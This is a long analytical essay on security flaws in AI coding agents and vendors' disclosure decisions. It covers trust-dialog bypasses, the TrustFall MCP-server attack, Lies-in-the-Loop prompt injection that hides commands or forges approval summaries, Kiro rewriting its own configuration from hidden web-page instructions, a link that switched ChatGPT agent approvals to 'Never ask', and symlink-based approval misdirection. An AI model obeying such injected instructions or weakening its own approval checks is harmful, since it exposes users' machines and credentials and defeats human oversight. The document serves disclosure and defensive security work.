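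CVE-2026-33068, published in March 2026, is a flaw that let a project suppress Claude Code's trust dialog. Claude Code has a mode named `bypassPermissions`, in which it acts without asking for approval. According to GitLab, a project could request that mode in its settings, and Claude Code would then silently skip the dialog when the user first opened the folder. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) attributes this to Claude Code reading the project's settings before deciding whether to ask about trust. Version 2.1.53 reversed the order of these steps.

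The advisory of 24 April concerned a Git feature that lets several folders share one repository. Each extra folder contains a file that points to the shared data, and Claude Code used that file when it checked whether the user had already trusted the project. An attacker could make the file point to another folder that the user trusted, and Claude Code would then skip the dialog and run the attacker's hooks. GitLab adds that the attacker had to know or guess the trusted folder's path.

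According to Crosley, this flaw affected versions from 2.1.63 onwards, so it seems to have been introduced after Anthropic fixed the March flaw. He concludes that Anthropic's tests did not enforce the general rule behind the two fixes. He is inferring this from outside the company, but the sequence supports him. He proposes that the program should interpret nothing inside a project until the user has trusted the folder. He also suggests testing each new version on a deliberately hostile project, with files marked to reveal whether the program reads them before then.

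Taken literally, Crosley's rule would prevent an informative dialog, because a program can't list a project's MCP servers without reading the file that defines them. A workable version would let the program read that file to display it, but would not let the contents start anything or influence the decision about trust.

Nobody involved in these cases held the user responsible. The user had opened a folder but had not agreed to anything. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the official record of the first flaw, classifies the user's part as only passive interaction.

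### The inadequate warning of 2025

Before they found the MCP flaw, Donenfeld and Vanunu had reported that a hook could run without a further prompt once the user accepted Claude Code's trust dialog. A hook in their test project opened the calculator at the start of each session. The dialog at the time warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". When they clicked "Yes, proceed", the calculator opened at once. They had expected another prompt, because Claude Code asked before running commands in an ordinary session.

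Anthropic treated the report as a vulnerability even though the user had accepted the dialog and nothing had bypassed it. The advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), has "Insufficient Startup Warning" in its title. Anthropic acknowledged in it that the dialog had not properly explained that accepting would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. It scored the flaw 8.8, one point lower than if the attack had needed no click.

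Anthropic fixed the flaw by rewriting the warning. When Donenfeld and Vanunu returned to Claude Code to study MCP servers, they found that the new dialog mentioned commands in the project's MCP file and stressed the risk of going ahead. They judged that it would make users much harder to trick, so they looked for a way around the dialog and found CVE-2025-59536.

This advisory is the closest precedent for TrustFall. Utevsky lists three of Anthropic's earlier patches but omits this one, although it supports his argument better than any of them. Those three all concern things that happened before the user agreed to anything. With this advisory, in August 2025, Anthropic accepted that a user could click yes without having been properly warned.

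### TrustFall

To carry out TrustFall, an attacker publishes a project with two small configuration files. One defines an MCP server under an ordinary name such as "linter", and the other approves it. A developer downloads the project, starts Claude Code in the folder and presses Enter at the trust dialog. The server then runs with all the developer's privileges. It can read access keys and other projects' source code, and keep a connection open to the attacker. The attacker can write the whole program inside the configuration file, so a reviewer who looks for suspicious scripts may find none. Claude Code opens as usual and shows no sign of the attack.

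The attack would have worked against the earlier dialog too, if the user had ignored the warning. That dialog warned users that the project's MCP file could execute code, and let them trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled, or refuse. In version 2.1 Anthropic replaced it with a shorter one that asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". In the version Utevsky tested, 2.1.129, the dialog did not mention MCP servers or offer to disable them, and it preselected "Yes, I trust this folder".

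Utevsky also objects to the word "here". It suggests that the permission covers only the folder, but an MCP server can read anything the user can read, anywhere on the machine.

After Anthropic answered the report, Adversa tested three other agents that run in a terminal. All three started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, and preselected the answer that allowed it. The information in the prompts differed.

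| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI gave users the most information, but the attacker chooses the server names in its list. A user who sees "linter" there learns that some program will start but not what it will do. To find out, the user would have to read the command in the configuration file, and even the command may show only that the program downloads something else.

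Once Adversa had seen the same behaviour in four products, it stopped treating TrustFall as one vendor's bug. Utevsky argues that a researcher can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor but not a convention. His report therefore includes Anthropic's decision but none from Google, Cursor or GitHub. Anthropic's basic design is normal for such tools, which makes it harder to call negligent. But Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI both showed users information about MCP servers, as Claude Code itself had done earlier, so a more informative prompt was clearly practical.

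Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Utevsky's summary, Anthropic treats the trust dialog as the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who accepts it has consented to everything in the configuration files. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the dialog, but the boundary works as designed when code runs after the user accepts.

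Adversa accepts that Anthropic may treat the user's trust decision as the boundary, but argues that users can't make an informed decision because the dialog doesn't tell them what they are agreeing to. Help Net Security asked Anthropic for comment for its article *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* and had no reply by the time of publication, so Anthropic's reasons are known mainly through Adversa's account. Those reasons fit Anthropic's responses to other disclosures. VentureBeat groups TrustFall with three of them and sees a pattern in which Anthropic treats the user's trust decision as the boundary. One of the three is an OX Security report on how local MCP servers start, which Anthropic described as expected behaviour.

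### How much one general "yes" can cover

Utevsky argues that a reasonable user would understand "trust this folder" as a question about the code inside it, not as permission for a program to start silently and read files elsewhere on the machine. In his view, a user who answers yes therefore hasn't consented to the program doing so.

Anthropic could reply that general permission always covers some things nobody lists. A project can influence Claude Code through its settings, hooks, MCP servers, written instructions and several other kinds of file, and a dialog that explained them all would be too long for most people to read. The current dialog text does include the word "execute". And a developer who trusts a project will usually build and run it soon, which gives the project's code the same access to the machine that an MCP server has.

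That last point is strong for a developer who has already decided to run the project. But many people open an unfamiliar project in a coding agent to decide whether to run it. Help Net Security describes the older habit as looking inside before running anything. For these users, inspecting the project and running its code are separate decisions, but the trust dialog combines them.

Claude Code's other prompts also affect what users expect. In Manual mode it asks before running most commands, so a user can reasonably assume that trusting a folder only lets the agent start work and that it will ask again before doing anything risky. Even Donenfeld and Vanunu, professional security researchers studying the product, assumed this about hooks. The dialog they saw encouraged the mistake by referring to the user's permission. The current dialog no longer has that misleading wording, though it is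 incomplete, and this difference gives Anthropic some ground for treating the two reports differently.

The 2025 advisory still sets a standard that the current dialog does not clearly meet. Anthropic wrote then that users needed to know Claude Code could execute files without additional confirmation. The version 2.1 dialog mentions executing files but not that this can happen without additional confirmation. Anthropic could have said so briefly, since its earlier dialog included a warning about MCP servers and still fitted on the screen. When the missing information is this serious and this easy to provide, a general yes seems too weak a basis for holding the user responsible.

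A clearer dialog might not stop many attacks, though. Utevsky himself writes that developers click through prompts like this dozens of times a week. People who don't read the current text won't read an extra sentence either, so adding one could at most settle more fairly who is to blame. To protect them, the vendor would have to change what happens when they press Enter without reading.

Most of Utevsky's proposals do that. He wants Claude Code to ignore any approval of MCP servers or particular tools that comes from inside the project. He also proposes a separate dialog for MCP servers, with "no" preselected, where the user would approve each new server once. Teams that rely on shared servers would lose a little convenience, since every member would have to opt in on their own machine.

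An organisation can already impose something similar on its own computers. Claude Code's centrally managed settings override everything in a project, and an administrator can use them to prevent a project from approving its own servers. Adversa's Alex Polyakov told Help Net Security that he had not often seen companies do this. The settings also don't protect a developer who works alone and has never heard of them.

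### The stricter warning for another setting

Adversa's other main argument is that Anthropic treats a less dangerous setting more strictly. If a project requests `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code shows a second dialog after the trust dialog, with a red warning and "No, exit" preselected. It shows no second dialog if a project approves its own MCP servers. According to Utevsky, Anthropic also blocks projects from using certain other settings, including the one that turns on Auto mode.

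He calls the MCP approval strictly more dangerous because the attacker's program starts immediately, whatever the model does. Under `bypassPermissions`, nothing happens until the model decides to run a command, so a malicious project will probably, but not certainly, get its code to run.

"Strictly" goes too far, however, because each setting is worse in one respect. `bypassPermissions` removes the later approval prompts, so the user is also exposed to instructions hidden in web pages or other material that the project's author never touched. Commands run in that mode also have the user's full privileges. Utevsky concedes this and adds that the model's judgement keeps the commands to the project in practice, but a successful prompt injection corrupts that judgement. Approving an MCP server, by contrast, starts a particular program, and a careful user can look up its command beforehand.

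Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces. It described the red warning as an extra layer of defence on one surface, and said its absence on the other did not mean a boundary was missing. This is a fair point about security design in general, because vendors would add extra protection less often if each addition counted as an admission that everything else was unsafe.

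The reply is a weaker defence of Anthropic's statement about consent. If accepting the trust dialog means consenting to the whole project configuration, the user has already consented to `bypassPermissions` before the red warning appears. Anthropic asks again, presumably because it doubts that people who trusted the folder meant to allow that. The same doubt applies to a program that starts without a second prompt. In Utevsky's account, Anthropic explains why the two settings could differ but not why users need less warning about MCP servers.

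The comparison shows that Anthropic already had a suitable prompt in the product and had decided that one project setting was too risky to be covered by the general question alone. It doesn't prove that TrustFall is a vulnerability, and Anthropic could make its treatment consistent by removing the red warning.

### Automated builds, where nobody can answer

Many software projects run an agent automatically when someone proposes a change, which GitHub calls a pull request. Almost anyone can submit one to a public project. The agent might review the new code or sort incoming bug reports. It runs in headless mode on a temporary server that often holds credentials for publishing the software or reaching the company's cloud accounts.

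No trust dialog appears when Claude Code runs in an automated workflow, because there is no terminal to show it in. Utevsky says an attacker could submit a pull request that adds an MCP server to the project. If the workflow runs Claude Code on that version of the files, the server starts without anyone's approval. He reports that Anthropic's official GitHub Action, the package most projects use for this, approved project servers automatically. By his account, the attacker therefore did not need the settings file that TrustFall requires on a developer's machine. Adversa tried the attack on its own repository. Within seconds of the workflow starting, the test program had sent out the server's environment variables, including a secret Adversa had planted.

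The test shows that the route worked, but not how many real projects were exposed. A project's exposure depends on which pull requests its workflow accepts and which credentials the owner gives that workflow. Utevsky advises owners to run Claude Code only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and to keep valuable credentials off any server where it reads untrusted changes.

Neither Utevsky nor Help Net Security reports a separate decision from Anthropic on this variant. Anthropic's reason for declining TrustFall can't apply to it, since nobody in an automated build has clicked "Yes, I trust this folder". Anthropic could say that the workflow's owner consented by choosing to run Claude Code there, and its documentation gave some notice. By October 2025, Anthropic's *How we approach security* stated that Claude Code did not verify trust when it ran non-interactively with a certain option,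 and the documentation still included that sentence in August 2026.

An owner who read the sentence would know that no dialog appears, but would still have to work out that a stranger's pull request could start a program. Trusting one's own project is different from trusting every change that strangers propose to it. Anthropic has also shown that a headless run need not skip the check. One version of the documentation made an exception for runs that create a separate working copy of the project, and required a user to have already trusted the folder in those cases.

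Google fixed a closely related problem in Gemini CLI. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI in headless mode automatically trusted the folder it ran in and loaded the project's configuration. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an attacker could put malicious environment variables in that configuration and make the build server run code. Researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security reported the flaw through Google's reward program, and Google published its advisory on 24 April. From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI loads these files in headless mode only if someone has explicitly marked the folder as trusted.

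The flaw scored 10.0, the highest possible, partly because the attack required no user action. If it had required a click, the score would have been 9.6. Some of the remaining difference from the 8.8 Anthropic gave the hooks warning arises because the formula also considers whether an attack can affect systems beyond the vulnerable program. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537, although OSV's record still showed no CVE in early May.

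Google accepted that automated builds relying on the old behaviour would stop loading their project settings until their owners updated the builds. The advisory tells owners who handle only trusted changes to mark the folder as trusted by setting a single variable. It tells owners who handle strangers' changes to follow Google's guidance on hardening the workflow before setting the same variable. If they skip the hardening, they bring back much of the old danger, but Google can at least point to their decision to set the variable.

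The same advisory covers a second flaw, which did involve prompt injection. Gemini CLI has a mode called "yolo" that approves the agent's actions automatically. Owners could list the commands they wanted to permit, but in this mode the program ignored the details of the list. Someone who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed every command, and instructions hidden in a public bug report could exploit this. Google changed the program to enforce the list.

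The two companies' cases differ, since Google's flaw worked through environment variables and Adversa's TrustFall attack works through MCP servers, and Google has not had to rule on TrustFall. Google's decision is consistent with its rejection of SymJack, where it relied on the user's explicit approval, because the headless case involved no approval. Anthropic's stated position on TrustFall also depends on the user's approval, which is missing in automated builds. The automated-build variant therefore looks like a vulnerability even to someone who agrees with Anthropic about the dialog.

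### What has changed since May 2026

Anthropic has tightened some of the relevant behaviour since Adversa published TrustFall. Two commands list a user's MCP servers and check whether they work. In a folder the user has not yet trusted, these commands now ignore approvals that came with the project and leave its servers marked as pending. Anthropic's documentation as of autumn 2026 includes the sentence "A cloned repository can't approve its own servers", but it refers only to these two commands in untrusted folders.

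According to Claude Code's release notes, as copied in *Compare Versions*, the two commands that check on servers could previously approve and connect to a project's servers automatically when another program was reading their output. A script written only to list the servers could therefore have started them.

Version 2.1.207 closed a related gap. Claude Code reads a second settings file, meant for one developer's personal preferences and normally kept out of the shared project. Utevsky had warned that an attacker could include such a file in a malicious project. Claude Code now waits for the user to trust the folder before it applies approvals from that file, and then checks whether the file came with the repository.

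These changes mostly protect people who have not yet accepted the trust prompt. TrustFall begins after they accept it, and it is less clear whether the changes help there. Anthropic now writes that servers defined by a project "have their own approval prompt", which some sessions skip. Claude Code already had such a prompt when Adversa tested it, and the attack got past it by approving the server in the project's settings. According to the documentation, the two listing commands ignore a project's approvals "until you trust the workspace", which suggests that the approvals count afterwards. If they do, pressing Enter once to accept the trust prompt can still start a stranger's server.

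The trust dialog seems to have become more informative. Utevsky reported in May that it listed nothing, and that a project could grant the agent permission to use particular tools without notifying the user. Anthropic's permissions documentation now describes a dialog that lists the permission-granting rules in a project's settings. That addresses part of his complaint about disclosure. To address the rest, the dialog would also have to name the programs about to start and show the commands that start them.

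## Lies-in-the-Loop: when the attacker influences the text of the prompt

Anthropic chose the wording of Claude Code's trust dialog, and an attacker who created a malicious project could not change it. An approval prompt, by contrast, displays a command that the language model has just written, along with a short description of it, so an attacker whose instructions reach the model can influence what the user reads before answering.

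In August 2025 the security firm Checkmarx reported an attack of this kind on Claude Code. It named the technique Lies-in-the-Loop, after "human in the loop", the usual term for designs in which a person must approve an AI system's sensitive actions. Anthropic closed the report as informative. That autumn Microsoft declined a related report about the GitHub Copilot Chat extension for Visual Studio Code.

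### A command above the top of the window

Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, published in September 2025, begins with a simpler flaw. The researchers gave a file a name that contained a command. When they asked Claude Code to run a Git command on every file in the folder, Claude Code copied the name into the command line without marking it as a name, so the computer also ran the command hidden there. In this test, that command only opened the calculator.

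Claude Code had shown an approval prompt first. Checkmarx reported the flaw on 27 August, and Anthropic's automated account on HackerOne replied that the prompt let the user review and reject the command. The account closed the report but invited Checkmarx to come back if it found a way to run code without a prompt.

Checkmarx set out to show how little the prompt protected people. Its researchers posted a GitHub issue, a bug report or request that anyone can submit to a public project. They wrote instructions in it for Claude Code to attach a second command and a long passage of harmless text to a routine Git command. They then had Claude Code work on the issue, using a shortcut that Anthropic's best-practice guide recommended for the job. Claude Code displayed the whole command when it asked for approval, but the harmless text filled the terminal window and pushed the second command off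 the top. If the user pressed Enter, the second command ran and opened the calculator.

In a more elaborate version, the visible text looked like the result of a security review that had found a critical flaw in the developer's own code, with an offer to fix it. Checkmarx writes that this worked on every developer who agreed to take part. It doesn't say how many there were or how it chose them, so the test shows that developers can fall for the trick but not how often they would. The model didn't always follow the injected instructions, and Checkmarx says only that the attack works "surprisingly often".

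To test whether the model would refuse anything worse than opening a calculator, the researchers published a software package whose installation script tried to give an outsider control of the machine, and had Claude Code install it. The script ran, and it failed only because the computer lacked a program it needed. As with `npm test`, a user who read the command carefully would not have seen the danger, because it was inside the package.

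### What worked and what Checkmarx only expected

Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, published in December 2025, describes further ways to influence a prompt. For example, an attacker could put harmless text before the dangerous command as well as after it. A user who scrolled all the way up would then see harmless text and might stop checking. Checkmarx says nothing prevents this, but does not describe a separate test of it.

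Its researchers did manage to change the one-line description that Claude Code attaches to some prompts. A prompt can therefore show the true command with a false summary. Many users probably read the summary instead of the command, especially if the command is long or uses options they don't know.

Checkmarx's work on Copilot Chat concerned its use of Markdown, a simple notation in which certain characters produce headings, links or boxes of code. If a program interprets Markdown in an attacker's text, the attacker can create things that look like part of the program's interface. The researchers found that Copilot Chat did interpret such text, but only after the user had answered the prompt. Until then, the command appeared correctly inside a code box. For convenience, they had typed the text into the chat themselves instead of planting it in material for the agent to read. They acknowledge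 that the flaw posed no additional risk in this case.

Checkmarx is concerned about an agent that interprets the formatting before the user answers. An attacker could then end the code box early, move the real command out of sight and display a harmless command in a new box. The user could read everything that appeared to be the command and still approve something else. Checkmarx guesses that such an agent "either already exists or will in the future", but names none.

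Press coverage blurred this difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that injected content can in some cases replace dangerous commands with innocuous ones, but Checkmarx had only predicted this. The article later says, correctly, that the formatting in Copilot Chat appeared after approval.

### Anthropic's and Microsoft's reasons

Checkmarx reported the hidden command to Anthropic on 28 August 2025, one day after reporting the first flaw. This time a staff member replied. They confirmed that the user still had to select "Yes" and concluded that the attack was outside Anthropic's threat model, because the user had explicitly permitted the command. They wrote that users have to review every prompt carefully, "including scrolling up to see the entire prompt". Anthropic again said it would be interested in an attack that ran without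 the user's consent.

Checkmarx disagreed with Anthropic's explanations but called them consistent and clear. They are consistent with each other, but harder to reconcile with the advisory on hooks that Anthropic published the same month. There, Anthropic accepted that the warning had been insufficient even though the user had also clicked yes. The best explanation for the difference is that the trust dialog had left out a fact the user needed, whereas Checkmarx's prompt contained the whole command. On that reading, the user is responsible for finding the information once Anthropic has included it somewhere in the prompt.

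The false one-line description is a harder case for Anthropic. Checkmarx did not write about it until December, so the August reply doesn't cover it. A user who scrolls up can still find the real command, but the description in Claude Code's own interface contradicts it. Anthropic chose to put a description there, presumably so that people would rely on it.

Microsoft received its report on 15 October 2025 and closed it on 4 November without a fix. In the reply, which Checkmarx prints in full, Microsoft wrote that the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably across environments and came with warnings meant to reduce the risk. It also cited Workspace Trust, which assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run. Microsoft said its severity classification for AI reflected this principle, although the published version doesn't mention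 trusted folders.

Some of these reasons are better than others. Microsoft didn't list the non-default actions, but the demonstration depended on someone typing the attacker's text into the chat. The point about warnings is also sound, since the user saw an accurate prompt before answering. Unreliable reproduction is a weaker reason because it applies to almost every prompt injection. Checkmarx expects attackers to plant the same text in many places, so they would need only a few successes.

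Workspace Trust is poorly suited to this kind of attack. A developer who trusts a folder has judged the files in it, not an issue that a stranger posts on GitHub the following week. Microsoft's refusal is still easier to defend than Anthropic's, because Checkmarx had not shown that Copilot Chat users would be misled before deciding whether to approve. Microsoft called the report "a thoughtful observation" and passed it to its engineers to look for ways to make the behaviour more transparent.

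### When the injection reaches the defence

Approval prompts are a commonly recommended defence against prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit whose security guidance is widely used by developers, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Checkmarx notes that OWASP recommends human approval against two of them, prompt injection and "excessive agency" (giving an AI system more power than it should have). SC Media summarises the advice as requiring the user's explicit confirmation before the model can trigger anything irreversible.

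Google gives similar advice. It says its assistant Gemini may ask for confirmation of a risky operation, such as deleting a calendar event. Checkmarx quotes Google as calling this approach "a final safeguard" against the results of a successful injection. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, Google's guidance for app developers, recommends always requiring explicit approval before a model changes settings, buys something or sends a message.

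Vendors also fix injection flaws by adding confirmation prompts. According to AWS (2025), Amazon updated its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, in July 2025 to ask the user before running commands that researchers had found it could run without confirmation.

All of this advice assumes that a person can catch what the model missed. In Checkmarx's attack, however, the injection that made the model produce a dangerous command also made it write the reassuring text that the person read around that command.

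The prompt still has some value. In Checkmarx's tests, Claude Code displayed the command it was about to run, and the attacker could surround the command with other text but not remove it. A user who found and understood that line could still have stopped the attack. The one-line description offers no such assurance, because it can contain any text. A prompt is therefore a better defence when the user can easily see the part that determines what will happen, rather than depending on an explanation of it.

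The prompt in Google's calendar example is comparatively easy to judge, because Gemini shows the user the events it has found and most people know what deleting an appointment means. A terminal command can run to hundreds of characters and start programs the user has never heard of. Gemini also has other defences, such as removing suspicious links from its answers. Checkmarx points out that coding agents usually lack several of the other safeguards OWASP recommends, because their job requires them to run commands. The approval prompt therefore has to stop more attacks in a coding agent than in a calendar, even though users find it harder to read.

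A Google paper on agent security, which Willison quotes, requires both human confirmation and an agent that can reliably distinguish its user's instructions from everything else it reads. Until agents can do that, they depend heavily on the confirmation prompt.

### How much a user can be expected to read

Checkmarx accepts part of Anthropic's argument. It compares the policy to "buyer beware" and agrees that a very cautious user might notice the hidden command. In the December post, it says that users naturally take on some responsibility when they are asked to decide, and calls this reasonable. Anthropic's position also has a practical argument behind it, since a vendor can't tell whether a user has read a prompt, and developers do sometimes approve long commands that they wanted.

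People scroll up only if they have a reason to think something is there. In the demonstration, the visible part of the prompt looked like a complete and sensible request. The attacker decided how much text to add and Anthropic decided how Claude Code would display it, so the user controlled neither. Claude Code could have shown the beginning of the command next to the question, or stated how many lines were out of view. Anthropic could have made either change without knowing what the developer intended.

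Anthropic's answer therefore seems adequate for a short command that the user can see in full, but weak when an attacker has made the command too long to fit in the window. Even with a short command, Claude Code's handling of the file name was an ordinary programming error, and Anthropic had good reason to fix it whether or not approving the command made the user responsible for the attack.

Checkmarx compares Lies-in-the-Loop with phishing and recommends training for both. But it observes that most people have heard of phishing, while few know that an agent's request for permission might contain an attacker's text. Employers also have tools to filter phishing messages, but in September 2025 Checkmarx knew of no reasonable equivalent for approval prompts.

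### What better prompts would cost

Checkmarx suggests that an agent write the one-line description only after the rest of the prompt is complete, so that the description reflects the final command. It admits that it doesn't know how Claude Code produces the descriptions now. The change would probably make false descriptions rarer. But if a language model writes the description, it has to read the attacker's text and may be misled again. A conventional program would not have that weakness, but it could describe only the kinds of command its developers had planned for.

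A limit on prompt length would have blocked the August attack in the form Checkmarx tested. Checkmarx doesn't regard a limit as a substantial defence by itself, but it argues that very long prompts rarely help anyone. When a task needs a long command, the agent could split it across several shorter prompts, but the user would then have more prompts to answer and might pay less attention to each.

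Agents could also pass a command and its arguments to the operating system separately. The system would then treat a file name only as a name, whatever characters it contained, which would fix the flaw Checkmarx reported first. This would make agents somewhat less flexible, since developers often want them to chain several commands on one line.

Escaping means displaying special characters as plain text instead of interpreting them. It is a routine precaution in web development and probably the easiest of these measures to implement. It would prevent an attacker from imitating the interface with Markdown, but it would not stop a misleading summary or a command hidden by the length of the text.

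Checkmarx also advises users to consider agents with richer interfaces. In its tests, Claude Code marked off a prompt in the terminal with only a thin border, while Copilot Chat set it apart much more clearly. But richer formatting also gives attackers more to misuse, so Checkmarx says visual cues help only if the agent isn't vulnerable to injected Markdown.

Another option is an automatic check between the agent and the user that looks for suspicious commands or for descriptions that don't match the commands. It would sometimes block legitimate work, and attackers would learn to get around it. If the check used a language model, they could try to inject instructions into that model too. The classifier in Claude Code's Auto mode is related, but it evaluates the action rather than the wording of an approval prompt.

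Sandboxing is the defense that depends least on what the user reads. Checkmarx thinks it could be the best solution but doubts that a coding agent can be properly confined and still useful. Anthropic had already reported using a sandbox for its own work, which suggests Checkmarx was too pessimistic. An attacker could still try to influence the request that Claude Code shows when a command needs access outside the sandbox.

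### Kiro: the user approved a page, and the agent changed a file

Better wording can't help if the program never shows a prompt for the dangerous step or carries out the step regardless of the answer. Both happened in Kiro, AWS's code editor with a built-in agent. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the flaw, which Fishbein, of the security company Intezer, found with Eran Segal of Kodem Security.

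In their demonstration, a developer asked Kiro to fetch a web page and follow its instructions. Kiro requested permission to open the unfamiliar address, and the developer agreed. The page looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained instructions, invisible to a human reader, to add an MCP server to Kiro's own configuration. Kiro wrote the file without asking, loaded the new configuration and started the server, which sent the computer's name, the user's name and the type of system to the researchers every ten seconds.

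The developer saw a summary of the documentation and a mention that Kiro had written a file, but not the file's contents. Sometimes Kiro also displayed a pop-up saying that the configuration had changed and asking for approval, but it loaded the configuration whatever the user answered. According to Fishbein, the attack succeeded within one or two attempts.

AWS could argue that the user consented, because the user told the agent to "follow the instructions" on the page. Fishbein says that a request to summarise a page would also be enough, but her published demonstration used the broader wording. The consent argument is weak in either case, because a person who asks an agent to follow a page's instructions means the ones they can see, and Kiro's permission request covered only the visit to the page.

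AWS did not blame the user. Intezer reported the flaw through HackerOne on 11 February 2026, and on 3 April AWS said that the latest release contained a fix. Fishbein confirmed that the attack no longer worked in version 0.11.130. AWS decided not to issue a CVE. The Hacker News asked AWS why but had received no answer when it published *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026).

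The decision is puzzling because AWS did issue a CVE for a related flaw in the same file-writing tool. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), the tool could also change a file that runs commands when someone opens a folder. AWS credits that finding to another security company, Cymulate, and doesn't mention Intezer. It also issued a CVE for a flaw in Strands Agents, its toolkit for building agents. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), injected text could switch off the prompt that should appear before a command runs.

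AWS had also known about this route into Kiro since July 2025, when, according to The Hacker News, Rehberger demonstrated it on the day Kiro was released. AWS responded by adding an approval prompt, but only in Supervised mode. In Autopilot mode, the default, Kiro continued to write the file without approval. AWS now requires approval in both modes before Kiro changes this file or certain others, and warns in its documentation that Supervised mode is "a code review workflow, not a security control".

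Version 1.0 goes further by making Kiro ask before any operation that the user hasn't already allowed. This closes the gap that Intezer found, but it relies on more approval prompts, so users need to see what Kiro is about to write, which they could not do during the attack.

### ChatGPT's agent builder: one click, no approval screen

In the other case, the attack turned off the approval prompts instead of forging one. OpenAI lets business customers build agents in ChatGPT that work with their email, files and calendars. A user describes the agent they want, and the builder sets it up. In July 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs described how an attacker could use a single link to set up an agent in someone else's account.

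The link led to the real ChatGPT site, but it also contained instructions, which the builder carried out immediately. A person who clicked it would have expected only to open a page. The builder created an agent, connected it to the victim's existing accounts and scheduled it to run every five minutes. By default, such an agent has to ask before taking actions such as sending mail, but the instructions changed the setting for the victim's Outlook account to "Never ask". The agent could then receive orders from the attacker by email and send back whatever it found.

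The attack required the victim to have already allowed ChatGPT to use these accounts, to be logged in, and to have access to the builder. None of this amounts to approving a new agent, and OpenAI didn't claim that it did. OpenAI accepted Zenity's report on 5 June 2026, one day after it was submitted, and fixed the flaw on 8 June. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions and that nobody had detected any abuse.

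Zenity Labs identified two causes. The builder acted on instructions in a link without user confirmation, and it let those instructions change the settings that decide when an agent needs approval. OpenAI's reported fix removes the first cause. If the builder still accepts changes to the approval settings in ordinary language, an attacker who found another way to get text into the builder could turn off the approval prompts again.

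## GhostApproval and SymJack: prompts that named the wrong file

In Checkmarx's attack on Claude Code, a user who scrolled up far enough could find the dangerous command in the approval prompt. In two related attacks from 2026, Wiz's GhostApproval and Adversa AI's SymJack, the whole prompt fitted on the screen but didn't show which file the agent would change. The file it named was only a pointer to another file, and the agent changed that other file. Some vendors fixed their products, and others answered that the user had approved the change.

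### How a symbolic link separates a name from a file

A symbolic link is a file system entry that holds the path of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system follows the path and opens the target. If `notes.txt` is a link to `diary.txt`, a program that writes to `notes.txt` changes the diary. Developers use links so that one file can appear in several places, and most programs don't check for them.

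Git can store symbolic links, so a project can deliver them to everyone who downloads it. macOS and Linux recreate the links without special privileges, according to Adversa, while Windows requires Developer Mode or an administrator's terminal. A link can point outside the project, for example to a file in the user's home folder. The attacker only has to know where that file is, and many important files are in the same place on most machines.

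A program can get a file's canonical path from the operating system, which is the file's real location once the system has followed every link. A program that checks only the name may treat a change as inside the project when it isn't. Programmers have made this mistake for decades. Wiz cites examples in package managers and in containers, which are meant to isolate programs from the rest of a machine.

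The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the errors that lead to vulnerabilities, lists following such links as CWE-61. Wiz also found CWE-451, in which an interface misrepresents critical information to the user. A vendor can fix either weakness separately. It can make the agent refuse to write through links that lead out of the project, which removes the need for a warning. Or it can let the agent follow the link but show the real path first, so that the user can make an informed choice.

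### GhostApproval in six products

Wiz built a project containing what looked like a settings file. In one version of the attack, the file was a link to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's computer. In another, it was a link to the startup file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The project's setup notes asked for an extra line in the "settings", so a developer who told the agent to follow them could give a stranger access to the machine. The Hacker News points out that the first version works only if the computer accepts remote connections and the attacker can reach it, and that there is no sign of anyone using GhostApproval in a real attack.

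All six products that Wiz tested followed the link. They differed in what they showed the user and when.

| Product | What the user saw | When the file changed | Outcome by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | After approval | Anthropic rejected the report |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | After approval | Fixed in version 3.0, with a CVE |
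| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | After approval | Fixed, CVE under consideration |
| Amazon Q Developer | An option to undo the edit | Before the user could answer | Fixed, with a CVE |
| Windsurf | Buttons to accept or reject the edit | Before the buttons appeared | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Augment | No request at all | Without approval | Acknowledged, no fix |

Users of Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf could not have authorised the edit, because it happened before they could accept or reject it. An undo button can restore the file, but it can't reverse a login that took place in the meantime. Augment showed no approval prompt, and it also read files through links without permission. Wiz planted a link to a file outside the project that contained fake cloud credentials. When Wiz asked Augment about the project's keys, Augment displayed the file's contents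 in the chat.

Those three products have serious flaws, but nobody approved anything, so they don't help settle whether approval makes the user responsible. Only Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for approval and then changed a different file from the one named in the prompt.

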